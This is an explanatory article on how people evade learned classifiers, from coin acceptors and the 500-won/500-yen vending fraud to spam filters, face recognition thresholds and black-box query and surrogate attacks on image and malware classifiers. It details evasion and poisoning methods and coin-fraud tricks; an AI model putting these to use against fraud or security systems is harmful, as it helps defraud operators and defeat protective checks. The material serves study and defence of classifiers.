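# How people and bots evade learned classifiers, from coin machines to face recognition

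## How a classifier decides and what evading it means

A classifier measures an input and assigns it to a class. A vending machine sorts pieces of metal into coins and fakes, an email filter sorts messages into inbox and spam, and a face recognition system matches a photograph to a named person or to nobody. Engineers write the rule for some classifiers by hand, but most modern classifiers learn it from examples. The operator supplies many inputs labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the rule until its answers mostly match the labels. Both kinds of classifier rely on measurements because they cannot directly detect what the operator cares about, such as whether the sender of an email is honest. Someone can therefore get a wrong decision by making a bad input measure like a good one. Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained classifier decides wrongly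 about it.

### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier measures properties of its input, called features, such as a coin's diameter, the words in an email, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It combines the features into a single score and compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes from reject to accept. SpamBayes, an email filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) attacked in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, works roughly this way. It rates each word by how often it occurred in past spam and in past ordinary mail, combines the ratings of all the words in a new message into a score, and compares that score with two thresholds. Messages that score between the two are labelled "unsure".

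Suppose a simple spam filter starts every message at 5 points, adds 1 for each word typical of ordinary mail, and subtracts 2 for "winner" and 3 for "prize". It accepts any message whose score reaches a threshold. Ten genuine messages score 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and ten spam messages score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A false rejection is a genuine message that the filter rejects, and a false acceptance is a spam message that it accepts.

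| Threshold | False rejections (of 10) | False acceptances (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the two groups overlap. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator has to measure something that separates the groups better.

Real systems behave the same way. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the face-search software behind Britain's Police National Database, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with stored custody images. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was among about 180,000 stored images and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. At a threshold of 0.90 the software found the right person in 91.9% of the first group and produced no false matches in the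 second. At 0.80 the figures were 99.0% and 2.7%, and at 0.70 they were 99.8% and 32.6%. That last step gains less than one percentage point of correct matches and multiplies the false ones by twelve. The laboratory's later test of a live street system, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), found the same pattern on a different scale: between thresholds of 45 and 63, correct recognitions fell from 93.8% to 83.1% and false alerts from 1.20% to none. (Each program has its own scale, so nobody can compare a 0.9 on one with a 63 on another.)

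Operators set the threshold according to which error hurts them more. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database search suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match dropped from 56% to 14%, forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Published figures may also cover only the error on which a system does well. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true. That is a good record on false alerts, but it doesn't count any wanted people the cameras missed.

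None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker. The people in the laboratory's tests were not trying to fool the classifier, and ordinary accuracy testing relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble those already collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that an adversary deliberately breaks this assumption. A classifier can falsely accept 1% of people who aren't trying to fool it and nearly 100% of those who know what to change.

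### Evasion as a search for the cheapest change

In its general form, the attacker's problem is:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept and x′ ∈ Φ(x)

Here x is the original input, such as a spam message, and x′ is the altered version. The cost function c measures how much it takes to turn x into x′, in money, hours, words changed or, for images, the size of the pixel differences. The trained classifier f returns "accept", which stands for whatever decision the attacker wants, when the score g(x′) reaches the threshold t. Φ(x) is the set of altered versions that still serve the attacker's purpose. For example, an advertisement must stay readable, a malicious program must still run, and a disguise must be wearable. The decision boundary is the set of inputs lying exactly between two decisions, and the successful x′ with the lowest c usually lies just across it.

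A message containing "winner", "prize" and one ordinary word scores 5 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 1 on the toy filter. With the threshold at 5, the spammer needs two changes to get it through, because the best single change, misspelling "prize" so that the filter no longer recognises it, adds only 3 points. At a threshold of 4 the spammer needs one change, and at 7 three. A stricter threshold therefore makes evasion harder, but it also blocks genuine mail. At 7, the filter blocks four of the ten honest messages.

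Φ often matters more than c. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, gives the example of detectors that inspect a program's code without running it. An attacker can insert instructions that never execute, but removing existing ones might break the program, so the attacker can only increase some features. A classifier that relied on features the attacker cannot change would be much harder to evade, whatever its accuracy on ordinary files.

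Most researchers have posed evasion as a balance of this kind between a changed label and the cost of the change, as *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) notes. The minimum-cost answer has a practical weakness, though. An input that barely crosses the line fails as soon as the operator nudges the threshold, an objection that *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) raises. The alternative is to fix a budget b and get as far past the boundary as it allows:

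maximise g(x′) subject to c(x, x′) ≤ b and x′ ∈ Φ(x)

The spammer in the toy example, who can make at most two changes, could misspell "prize" and add an ordinary word, for a score of 5, or misspell both bad words, for a score of 6. Either message gets through now, but only the second would still get through if the operator raised the threshold by one.

Research on evasion began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past linear filters, which add up weighted features much as the toy filter does, without spoiling the text for a human reader. Image classifiers followed in 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to evade classifiers with more complicated rules. They computed the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features move the score fastest, and followed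 it. According to *Wild Patterns*, the groups had different aims. Biggio's was studying how to evade detectors and maximised the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Szegedy's was trying to understand what neural networks had learned and looked for the smallest change that altered an image's label. It expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples, and the subject grew quickly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

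Evasion leaves the trained classifier unchanged, while poisoning makes f itself wrong by feeding the classifier inputs that change what it learns. Huang and colleagues demonstrated poisoning on SpamBayes by sending it spam full of everyday words. After training on those messages, the filter counted such words as signs of spam and began filtering out legitimate mail. A user who loses enough real mail may well turn the filter off, which helps the spammer. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an operator who retrains on incoming data also trains on whatever attackers send. Still, the attacks that Huang and colleagues knew spammers were using were mostly evasion, which doesn't require any influence over the training data.

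### What the attacker knows and wants

To solve either problem exactly, the attacker would need f, and attackers vary widely in how much they know about it. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, or white-box access, the attacker has the training data, the model's design and its internal settings. Few outsiders have this access, and testers assume it mainly to find the worst case. Partial knowledge, or gray-box access, covers everything in between; a typical gray-box attacker knows which features the system uses and what type of model it is, but has neither the training data nor the learned weights. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the classifier and usually relies on queries, which are inputs submitted to see how the classifier decides.

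An attacker without full knowledge of a classifier can train a surrogate model on similar data, alter an input until it fools the surrogate, and then try it on the real target. This works because an input that fools one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. The attacker also doesn't have to reconstruct the whole decision rule. Nelson (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that for one family of classifiers, an attacker can use queries to directly find an evasion that requires close to the smallest possible change. Better knowledge still helps, however. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, observes that an attacker with a more reliable estimate of the classifier needs to make fewer changes to the malicious program.

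Even a black-box attacker has to know, or find out, roughly what the system measures, which is why Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge." For example, padding a program with code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches what programs do when they run.

People who evade face recognition also differ in their goals. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) call it dodging when a person avoids being recognised as themselves, and impersonation when a person gets recognised as a particular someone else. They expected dodging to need smaller changes, and the geometry supports this because a dodger can cross whichever boundary is nearest, while an impersonator has to reach one specific region that may be far away. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, because the dodger only has to keep the score below it.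 At the strictest setting in the laboratory's street test, the system missed about one pass in six even by people who were not trying to hide.

How precisely an attacker can control a classifier's input depends on where they can intervene. A spammer controls every character that reaches the filter, while someone in front of a camera controls only their appearance, and lighting, pose and distance alter the picture before the software gets it. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real sensor a fake, such as a photo, mask or screen. Many systems use liveness detection to counter this by testing whether a live person is in front of the camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera by replacing its signal with prepared data, which gives the attacker the same precise control that a spammer has.

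### The cycle

Evasion tends to run in a cycle of four steps. First, evaders learn the rule through queries, a leak or guesswork. Second, somebody finds an easy change that defeats it. Third, the change spreads, since copying a trick takes far less effort than discovering it. Fourth, the operator alters the rule or the measurement, and the search starts again.

In *Facebook Immune System*, the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) describe one round of attack and defense. Phishers, who steal passwords by luring people to fake login pages, were sending messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts to hundreds of those accounts' friends. Facebook filtered on the text and the volume. The phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting tags and images, and varied the channels they used. Facebook then began filtering on users' spam reports and the messages'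 network addresses as well. Changing the wording had been easy for the phishers, but changing addresses forced them to use networks of hijacked computers, and the campaign ended. The engineers add that similar campaigns happen all the time.

The operator's two options in the fourth step, altering the rule and measuring something else, have different limits. Altering the rule can mean moving the threshold or retraining on the new attacks. Adversarial training prepares for attacks in advance by training the classifier on inputs altered to fool it. An opponent who learns of the defence can respond with an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that particular defence. *Wild Patterns* also points out that if a fake's features have become indistinguishable from those of a genuine input, no learning algorithm can separate them. Retraining can't help in that case, so the operator has to measure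 something else, preferably something hard to imitate.

Deploying a filter quickly sometimes matters more than making it more accurate. Stein and colleagues would rather deploy a filter with 2% false positives today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000.

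## Coins and slugs: copying what the machine measures

A vending machine checks a coin by measuring how the metal disturbs a few coils, so it will accept any other piece of metal that disturbs them in the same way. The trade calls such a piece a slug. It can be a washer, a blank disc or a foreign coin worth less than the one it stands in for. Coin acceptors are a good first case because they measure only a handful of features and their makers explained in patents how the machines accept or reject coins.

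### How an acceptor decides

Heiman (1987), in *Self Tuning Coin Recognition System*, describes an electronic acceptor built around coils. The coin rolls on its edge down a track between two walls, with a coil on each wall. The first pair of coils belongs to a circuit that oscillates at about 170 kHz when no coin is near. As the coin passes, the coils' magnetic field sets up small currents in the metal, and these change the frequency and strength of the oscillation by amounts that depend on the coin's diameter and material. A second pair of coils, in a circuit that oscillates at about 750 kHz, tests thickness. For each circuit a microprocessor notes the largest change in frequency, Δf, and divides it by the idle frequency f₀:

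F = Δf / f₀

The microprocessor compares F and the other readings with stored upper and lower limits, and the range between each pair of limits is called a window. If every reading falls inside its window, a gate lets the coin through to the cash box. Otherwise, the machine returns the coin. No part of the machine checks the picture on the coin. Another coil sits beyond the gate, partly to catch customers who lower a good coin into the machine on a string.

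A window is a pair of thresholds, so it has the usual trade-off between accepting slugs and rejecting genuine coins. Heiman's machine had wide and narrow sets of limits, and the owner could choose between them. The narrow set protected very well against slugs but tended to reject genuine coins that were worn or damaged.

### From boxes to clusters

If each coin is a point whose coordinates are its three readings, the three windows form a box, and the machine accepts every point inside it. A box takes only six numbers to store, but it fits real coins badly because it limits each reading independently of the others.

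In *Method and apparatus for improved coin, bill and other currency acceptance*, Dobbins and Vaks proposed a better shape for the region of readings that a machine accepts. Their patent, which dates from a filing in October 1990, belonged to Mars, whose electronics subsidiary made coin acceptors. They compared readings from a large set of genuine US quarters with readings from a foreign coin that people often used as a slug. On the material test, the two overlapped so heavily that no limit could keep out the foreign coin without also rejecting the vast majority of quarters. Their thickness and diameter readings overlapped only a little. Slugs that got inside the box mostly sat near its edges, where genuine coins seldom fall. A slug that matched a quarter's thickness was also more likely to match its diameter.

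So Dobbins and Vaks replaced the box with a cluster. They plotted the readings of many genuine coins in three dimensions and added a margin of about one count, the smallest step the machine records, to keep acceptance of genuine coins above 90%. Then they plotted known slugs in the same space and deleted the region that the two groups shared. The machine stores the remaining points in a table. It checks that a coin's readings fall inside the box, then looks up their exact combination in the table.

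Suppose each of three readings can be any whole number from −3 to +3, so the box contains 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. Tightening one limit by one step removes 49 of them, including many that belong to good coins, whereas the table can drop a single combination and keep the other 342.

The deleted region covers only slugs that the manufacturer has already collected and measured, so a new kind of slug may still have measurements that the machine accepts.

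### Teaching the window with slugs

Components age and temperatures change, so the same coin reads differently in January and in July. Sending out a technician to retune each machine is expensive, and Heiman's answer was to let the machine tune itself. At the factory somebody inserts eight genuine 5-cent coins. The machine averages their F values and sets the window at that average plus or minus a fixed amount. Once in service it goes on updating the average with each coin it accepts:

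new average = ((C − 1) × old average + F) / C

Here C is the number of coins accepted so far. When C reaches 32, the machine sets it back to 16. From then on, the newest coin carries between 1/31 and 1/16 of the weight, so the average keeps up with recent conditions.

The machine is vulnerable because it learns from the coins it accepts, and some of those may be slugs. Dobbins and Vaks give an example in which genuine coins centre on 0, the window runs from −3 to +3, and a certain slug centres on 5 but varies enough that a few examples read just under 3. The machine accepts those few, and each one moves the average towards the slug. Under Heiman's formula, with C starting at 16, sixteen slugs in a row that each read just inside the current limit would move the centre from 0 to about 2.1 and the upper limit from 3 to about 5.1, high enough to accept a typical slug. The lower limit would rise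 to about −0.9, so the machine would reject many genuine coins. Dobbins and Vaks write that if this continues, the machine ends up accepting every slug and few genuine coins.

This is a poisoning attack, and the patent that describes it was filed some two decades before Huang and colleagues wrote up their attack on SpamBayes. The attack is also cheap, because slugs that work buy something and the machine returns the ones that don't.

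Dobbins and Vaks offer two safeguards. One responds to coins that narrowly fail. On their scale, a rejected coin that reads between 3 and 4 is a near miss, and after one the machine moves the centre of its acceptance window from 0 to −1. The window then runs from −4 to +2, so a second slug that reads 2.5 fails, though it would have passed before the shift. Further rejected coins do not move the window again. The machine then counts the coins of that denomination it accepts, and moves the centre back to 0 when the count reaches a preset number. Another near miss can reset the count. For a slug that people often pass off as a quarter, they suggest waiting for ten or more genuine quarters.

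The rule makes sense if slugs come in batches. Someone who has just tried one probably has more, while an honest customer with a worn coin will probably insert a better one next. Dobbins and Vaks expect the shifted window to reject "essentially all" of the slugs and very few genuine coins, but they base this on an illustrative diagram, not on counts from machines in use. The shift also makes the machine accept readings from −4 to −3, which would help anyone whose slugs read too low. The patent's alternative, which moves only the upper limit from 3 to 2, avoids this.

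The other safeguard is that the machine accepts coins from the whole window but learns only from those near the middle. If an accepted coin's reading, M, is within a set limit of the centre, the machine adds the difference to a running sum, and when the sum grows large enough in one direction, the centre moves by one step. Accepted coins beyond that limit don't change the sum. With a limit of 1.5, say, a slug that reads 2.9 would still buy a drink, but a thousand of them would not move the window. Dobbins and Vaks add that the operator can then use a wider window and accept more worn coins, because coins at the edges no longer move the centre.

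A machine that ignores outliers may also ignore a real change. If a sudden change shifted every reading up by 5, genuine coins would read between 2 and 8. The few still accepted would all fall outside the learning limit of 1.5, so the window would never adjust. The patent partly corrects for this by multiplying each reading by the ratio of the long-run idle frequency to the present one. The machine measures the idle frequency when no coin is in front of the coils, so a slug can't affect it.

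### The 500-yen coin

Japan introduced its 500-yen coin in 1982 to meet the needs of the vending machine industry, according to Numismatic News' *Japan to Issue Redesigned 500-Yen Coin*. South Korea's 500-won coin had the same diameter and alloy but was worth about a tenth as much. It was slightly thicker and about half a gram heavier.

| Coin (all 26.5 mm across) | Weight | Metal | Won coin heavier by |
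|---|---|---|---|
| 500 won | 7.7 g | 75% copper, 25% nickel | |
| 500 yen, 1982–1999 | 7.2 g | 75% copper, 25% nickel | 0.5 g |
| 500 yen, 2000–2021 | 7.0 g | 72% copper, 20% zinc, 8% nickel | 0.7 g |
| 500 yen, from November 2021 | 7.1 g | 75% copper, 12.5% zinc, 12.5% nickel, in layers | 0.6 g |

News reports often mix up the three versions of the 500-yen coin. Asia Business Daily's *Received 500 Yen but It Was Actually 500 Won* compares the won coin's 7.7 g with 7.0 g for the "old" yen coin, but 7.0 g is the weight of the second version, not the one fraudsters first imitated. The Korea Times' *500 yen or 500 won?* (2025) gives the coins' weight as 0.6 grams, which is the difference between the won coin and the current yen coin. Official figures are available for the later two versions. Japan's Ministry of Finance's *Issuance of New 500-Yen Coin and Commemorative Coins* (2021) specifies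 7.1 g for the current coin, and in the ministry's test weighings, lots of 1,000 coins weighed exactly 7,000 g for the second version and 7,100 g for the current one. The 7.2 g figure for the first version comes from Numismatic News.

The coin already had the right diameter and alloy, so a fraudster only had to remove half a gram of metal. Some drilled depressions in the surface, according to The Japan Times' *Two held for using Myanmar coins* (2000). Others shaved the coin. The Japan Times' *Vending machine banditry continues man arrested* (1997) describes a man whom police accused of putting a shaved won coin into a machine and pressing the return lever. Pressing the lever without buying anything released a genuine 500-yen coin from the machine's own stock, worth about ten times as much as the altered coin.

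The trick spread quickly. In October 1997 police in Nagano reported 773 altered won coins from 60 machines around the city's main station. Between January and October 1999, police across Japan found 657,000 altered coins, most of them 500-won pieces. At 500 yen each, the altered coins would have been worth roughly 330 million yen, or about three million dollars at the time.

Operators couldn't set a threshold that separated altered won coins from real yen coins, because both gave the machines the same readings. Many kept out the fakes by refusing all 500-yen coins, including genuine ones. According to Web Japan's *New 500-Yen Coin Could End Vending-Machine Headache* (2000), around 70% of the country's 5.5 million vending machines, or nearly four million, no longer accepted the coin.

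Myanmar's kyat coin was so close to the 500-yen coin in size and weight that, unlike the won coin, it worked without drilling. It was worth about 1 yen. In May 2000 police in Osaka caught two sailors feeding kyat coins into a cigarette machine. The sailors had 25 of the coins left, along with 14 packs of cigarettes and 8,580 yen in change. Yet police recorded only 14 cases of kyat fraud from 1997 to 1999. Reported cases and recovered coins are different measures, but the gap between the kyat cases and the won coins recovered is wide enough to suggest that supply mattered more than the work of altering a coin. Won coins were presumably much easier to get in Japan.

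### Changing the metal

In August 2000 the government replaced the coin. The new one had the same diameter and nearly the same weight, but its alloy contained 20% zinc and much less nickel. The Japan Times, citing the finance ministry's announcement, reported that the change was meant to alter the coin's conductivity so that machines could reject the altered coins. Drilling a won coin reduces its weight but does not change the conductivity of the remaining metal. The new coin also had a hidden image and a milled edge, but the ministry acknowledged that vending machines would not recognise either, so these features could only help people who looked at the coin.

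The redesign protected a machine only if its owner reprogrammed it to refuse the old coin, but 2.5 billion old coins were still in circulation and remained legal money. The ministry estimated that the adjustment would cost 20,000 yen per machine for more than five million machines, or over 100 billion yen in total. That is about three hundred times the face value of all the altered coins police found in those ten months of 1999. Web Japan later put the cost at more than 40,000 yen per machine including labour, which would double the total, and expected many owners to keep refusing 500-yen coins instead. The damage was greater than the face value of the recovered coins, since operators also lost sales at every machine that refused the coin.

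Manufacturers meanwhile changed how the return lever works. Web Japan describes a mechanism that gives back the same coin the customer put in, so a person who inserts an altered won coin and presses the lever gets that coin back. The mechanism does not make the acceptor any better at recognising fakes.

Web Japan thought counterfeits were unlikely to return, because a fake would now need the same shape and metal as the real coin and still cost much less. Fakes appeared about three years later. *新５００円貨のこれまでの偽造について* (2005), a notice from Japan's Ministry of Finance on forgeries of the new coin, lists 380 identified since November 2003. Most vending machines would refuse 331 of them: 306 were nickel-plated brass, 19 were tin and lead, and six were reworked Philippine 5-peso coins. The other 49 were alloys of copper, nickel and zinc, like the real coin, but in different proportions. They varied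 a good deal, and the ministry thought that some could pass, depending on the machine. Their hidden images were so blurred that the lettering was almost unreadable, but a machine that measured only metal would not detect this.

The change of metal made the fraud harder but did not end it. In the 1990s a person needed Korean coins and a drill, but afterwards forgers had to cast or strike coins from something close to the right alloy. The count fell from 657,000 fakes that police took out of circulation to 380 that reached the mint for examination, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The forgers also improved, and Numismatic News reports that by 2012 people were successfully depositing "extremely well crafted" fakes in cash machines.

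### The 2021 coin and the slow refit

The third version came out on 1 November 2021. Its core, set inside a ring of another colour, has layers of different metals, which give acceptors something new to measure. The ridges on its edge have two different spacings, which the ministry calls a world first for a mass-produced coin. Tiny lettering around the inside of the rim is there for people to check.

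Adapting the machines took longer than making the coin. The ministry had planned to issue it in the first half of the 2021 financial year but delayed it because the pandemic had disrupted work on cash-handling equipment. Numismatic News reports an estimated cost of 490 billion yen, more than 4.5 billion dollars, to refit ticket machines, vending machines and cash machines.

Many owners decided not to pay. Kyoto Shimbun's *Why New 500-yen Coins Cannot Be Used in Vending Machines* (2023) reports that only four of 50 drinks machines tried in Kyoto in March 2023, sixteen months after the launch, took the new coin. A company with 487 car parks in the prefecture had converted only about 10% of its parking meters. Keihan Bus shelved the work, which would have cost around 100,000 yen for each of some 520 buses, over 50 million yen in all, at a time when more and more passengers were paying by card.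 Cash machines, station ticket machines and self-checkouts were mostly ready by then. The new coins made up only about a tenth of the 4.6 billion 500-yen coins in circulation, so an owner who waited lost few customers.

That was a sensible choice for each owner, but it delayed the benefit of the redesign. The government kept the older coins valid, and a machine that still accepts the 2000 coin is as vulnerable to good copies of it as it was before.

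### Won coins over the counter

Unaltered won coins have also turned up in shop tills. In November 2025 The Korea Times cited Japanese reports of customers paying with 500-won coins, by then worth about 53 yen, at restaurants, petrol stations, public baths and convenience stores. The owner of a Tokyo udon restaurant had received about fifteen in ten years. He has poor eyesight and cooks at the back, and at lunchtime customers leave their money on the counter and go. Financial News reports that a Tokyo bathhouse found its won coin only when counting the takings.

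A machine set for the newer yen coins would reject these coins because the metal is wrong. Any cashier could see that they also have the wrong country's name and design, which the machine can't detect, but a busy cashier goes by size, rough colour and the number 500. Colour is little help, since the silvery yen coins of 1982 to 1999 are still valid. A won coin therefore doesn't need drilling to get past a person in a hurry, because most people wouldn't notice in the hand the extra half gram that machines once detected.

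The cases fit the idea that better machines drove the fraud into small shops, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody has counted them, and nobody knows how many won coins shopkeepers took in the 1990s, when the machines attracted all the attention. Some of the customers may have mixed up their change. The udon restaurant's owner wanted to believe so, though a ramen shop owner in Fukushima traced his coin to a Japanese customer who looked to him like a habitual offender. The cases do establish that the redesigns protected the machines and left shopkeepers about as easy to fool as before. Passing coins in a shop also brings in much less money. The udon restaurant lost around 6,700 yen to fifteen coins over a decade, and whoever passed them had to order lunch each time, whereas a vending machine in 1999 would have paid out cash at the press of a lever.

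## How attackers learn a hidden rule

The makers of coin acceptors described their rules in patents, but companies that run spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems mostly keep theirs secret. An attacker can still learn a secret rule by reading what its designers have published, taking apart a copy of the product, trying inputs and watching what happens, or training a model that behaves like the original. The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole rule. For example, a spammer with one advertisement to deliver needs only one version of it that gets through the filter.

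Attackers can learn from details that researchers publish so others can check their results, and from manuals that cloud companies write for their customers. They can also test a product privately, as often as they like, if it runs on their own equipment. Someone who buys a coin acceptor can feed it slugs at home without any operator seeing the failures. A phishing filter inside a web browser runs on every user's computer, and researchers who took one apart recovered most of its scoring rules. Trial and error doesn't require expertise, since children share tricks for beating age checks, but a systematic search takes far fewer tries.

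### Finding a threshold in seven queries

Suppose a classifier accepts any reading at or above a hidden threshold somewhere between 0 and 100. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on could take 99 queries. Binary search tries the middle of the remaining range each time, so every answer rules out half of it. If the threshold is 37, the search runs as follows:

| Query | Reading tried | Answer | Threshold lies between |
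|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | accept | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | reject | 25 and 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | accept | 25 and 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | reject | 31.25 and 37.5 |
| 5 | 34.38 | reject | 34.38 and 37.5 |
| 6 | 35.94 | reject | 35.94 and 37.5 |
| 7 | 36.72 | reject | 36.72 and 37.5 |

After seven queries the range is 100 / 2⁷ = 0.78 units wide. Ten more queries would narrow it to less than a thousandth of a unit.

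### Repeating the search for every feature

Most classifiers combine many features, so an attacker can't try every combination. A classifier with 100 features, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked when an attacker can succeed with far fewer queries, a problem they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker starts with one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects, can submit any other input as a query, and knows how much less useful to them each change would make an input.

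Lowd and Meek measure cost as distance from the input the attacker would ideally send, such as the advertisement with the best sales pitch. They call the lowest cost of any version the classifier accepts the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC. The attacker must find an accepted version with a cost of at most k × MAC, so k = 2, for example, allows up to twice the minimum. The number of queries must also stay manageable, which they define as growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

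Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, are easy to attack when the attacker can adjust each feature freely. The attacker takes a rejected input and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted input. When the classifier first accepts the altered input, the last feature changed must affect its decision. A binary search on that feature finds the boundary. The attacker then treats the feature's weight as 1 and moves the feature one unit past the boundary, so that the input passes by one point.

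Each remaining feature now needs its own search. The attacker changes it by larger and larger steps until the classifier rejects the input, then uses binary search to find the exact distance d at which the answer flips. That distance uses up the spare point, so the size of the feature's weight is

|w| = 1 / d

If the answer flips when feature B falls by 0.25 units, B has a weight of 4, and if feature C has to fall by 2 units, C has a weight of 0.5. A feature that causes a rejection when it rises has a negative weight. If even a huge change makes no difference, the attacker treats the weight as zero. These weights are only relative, but that is enough because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision.

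The best feature to change is the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose a message falls 3 points short, and features A, B and C have weights of 1, 4 and 0.5 and cost 1, 8 and 0.25 per unit to change. Raising A by 3 units costs 3, raising B by 0.75 costs 6, and raising C by 6 costs 1.5. C is the best choice even though it has the smallest weight.

Words in an email are harder to search because each word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome may take an impractical amount of work. Their method avoids this problem by starting from a message that the filter accepts. The attacker lists how that message differs from the ideal advertisement, then undoes the differences one at a time, or replaces two with a single new one, as long as the filter keeps accepting the result. When no such step remains, the message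 has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter.

They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker knew almost none of the filters' 290,000 or so features and guessed ordinary English words. Against the easier filter, with a list of 1,000 random words, the median attack used 9,000 queries and changed 12 words. Against the harder one, with a 23,000-word dictionary, it used 261,000 queries and changed 23 words, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million queries. More than half of the attacks changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These percentages exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found even one word that mattered.

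Sending nine thousand test messages is practical for someone who sends millions, but making that many attempts at a vending machine is not. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew something about filters could use far fewer messages. They left open whether the answers would still be useful after the operator retrained the filter.

### Copying the classifier

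An attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate model, then work out how to evade the surrogate. This depends on transfer, which means that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. For example, two spam filters trained on different people's mail will both find "prize" mostly in spam, so both will count it against a message, and misspelling it will help against both. Image classifiers also learn shared patterns from similar data, although people can't list them as easily.

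*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a 2018 study, traced the effect to the two models' gradients. For a small change of size s along the surrogate's gradient, the target's score moves by roughly

s × G × cos θ

where G is the size of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the attack works as well as it would with full knowledge of the target. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees none. A target with a large G is easier to fool because its score reacts strongly to small changes.

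Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built surrogates without using the target's training data. For the target, they used an automated service from the company MetaMind to train a classifier of handwritten digits, which they could query but not inspect. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, used the target to label them, and trained their own neural network on those labels. Next they altered each image slightly in the direction that most affected their network's output, and used the target to label the results. Each round doubled the number of images, so after six rounds they had 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labelled images. They had also tried random noise as queries, but surrogates trained on it learned nothing useful.

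The surrogate was only 67% accurate, but 78.72% of the altered digits made with it fooled MetaMind's model. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits in a standard test collection, was 81.20% accurate, and 84.24% of its altered digits fooled the model. Simpler surrogates, built with only 800 queries, produced altered digits that fooled models from Amazon's and Google's training services 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. Amazon's documentation had also revealed what type of model its service used. The changes were large, up to 30% of the brightness range for each pixel, though the digits stayed legible. Papernot and colleagues had ordered the target models for their own accounts, so nobody was defending them against attack.

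### PDFrate: attacking with partial knowledge

PDFrate was a public website that scored PDF files for signs of malicious code. It passed each file to 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the percentage that voted "malicious". Its designers had disclosed which algorithm it used, described 135 of its 202 features and trained one version on a public collection of about 10,000 files. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) measured how much each piece of this information helped an attacker.

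Attackers could alter 68 of the features by adding content that PDF readers ignore, though they could only increase 33 of these. In some trials the attacker had the original training files, and in others had to collect different ones from web searches and a virus-scanning service. Some attackers knew the algorithm, while others used a different type of model as their surrogate. One attack copied the feature values of harmless files, and another used the surrogate's gradient to move a file's score and feature values towards those typical of harmless files.

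Before the attacks, 97 of the 100 malicious test files scored 100%. Copying harmless files lowered the median score to about 42% for an attacker who knew only the features, and to 28% for one who also had the training data and the algorithm. The gradient attack lowered it to about 33% with the features alone and 29% with the training data. Knowing some of the features was therefore enough to cause most of the drop in score. The surrogate built from other files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, little better than chance, but could still guide the attack.

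A commercial detector would probably have been harder to evade, because PDFrate was unusually well documented and the version under attack was never retrained. But the test files came from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made them easier for it to recognise.

### Query counts and transfer in 2025 and 2026

Query-based attacks now need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked live image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, using only the top label in each answer. Their method uses the statistics of the image itself to choose a starting pattern of lighter and darker pixels, which takes no queries. It then reverses the pattern in one group of pixels at a time and keeps the reversals that reduce the change needed to alter the label. With no pixel changing by more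 than 5% of the brightness range, the attack changed the top label on every test image at Google and Imagga, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. Under the same limit, the strongest earlier method succeeded on 53% of images at Google and 33% at Tencent.

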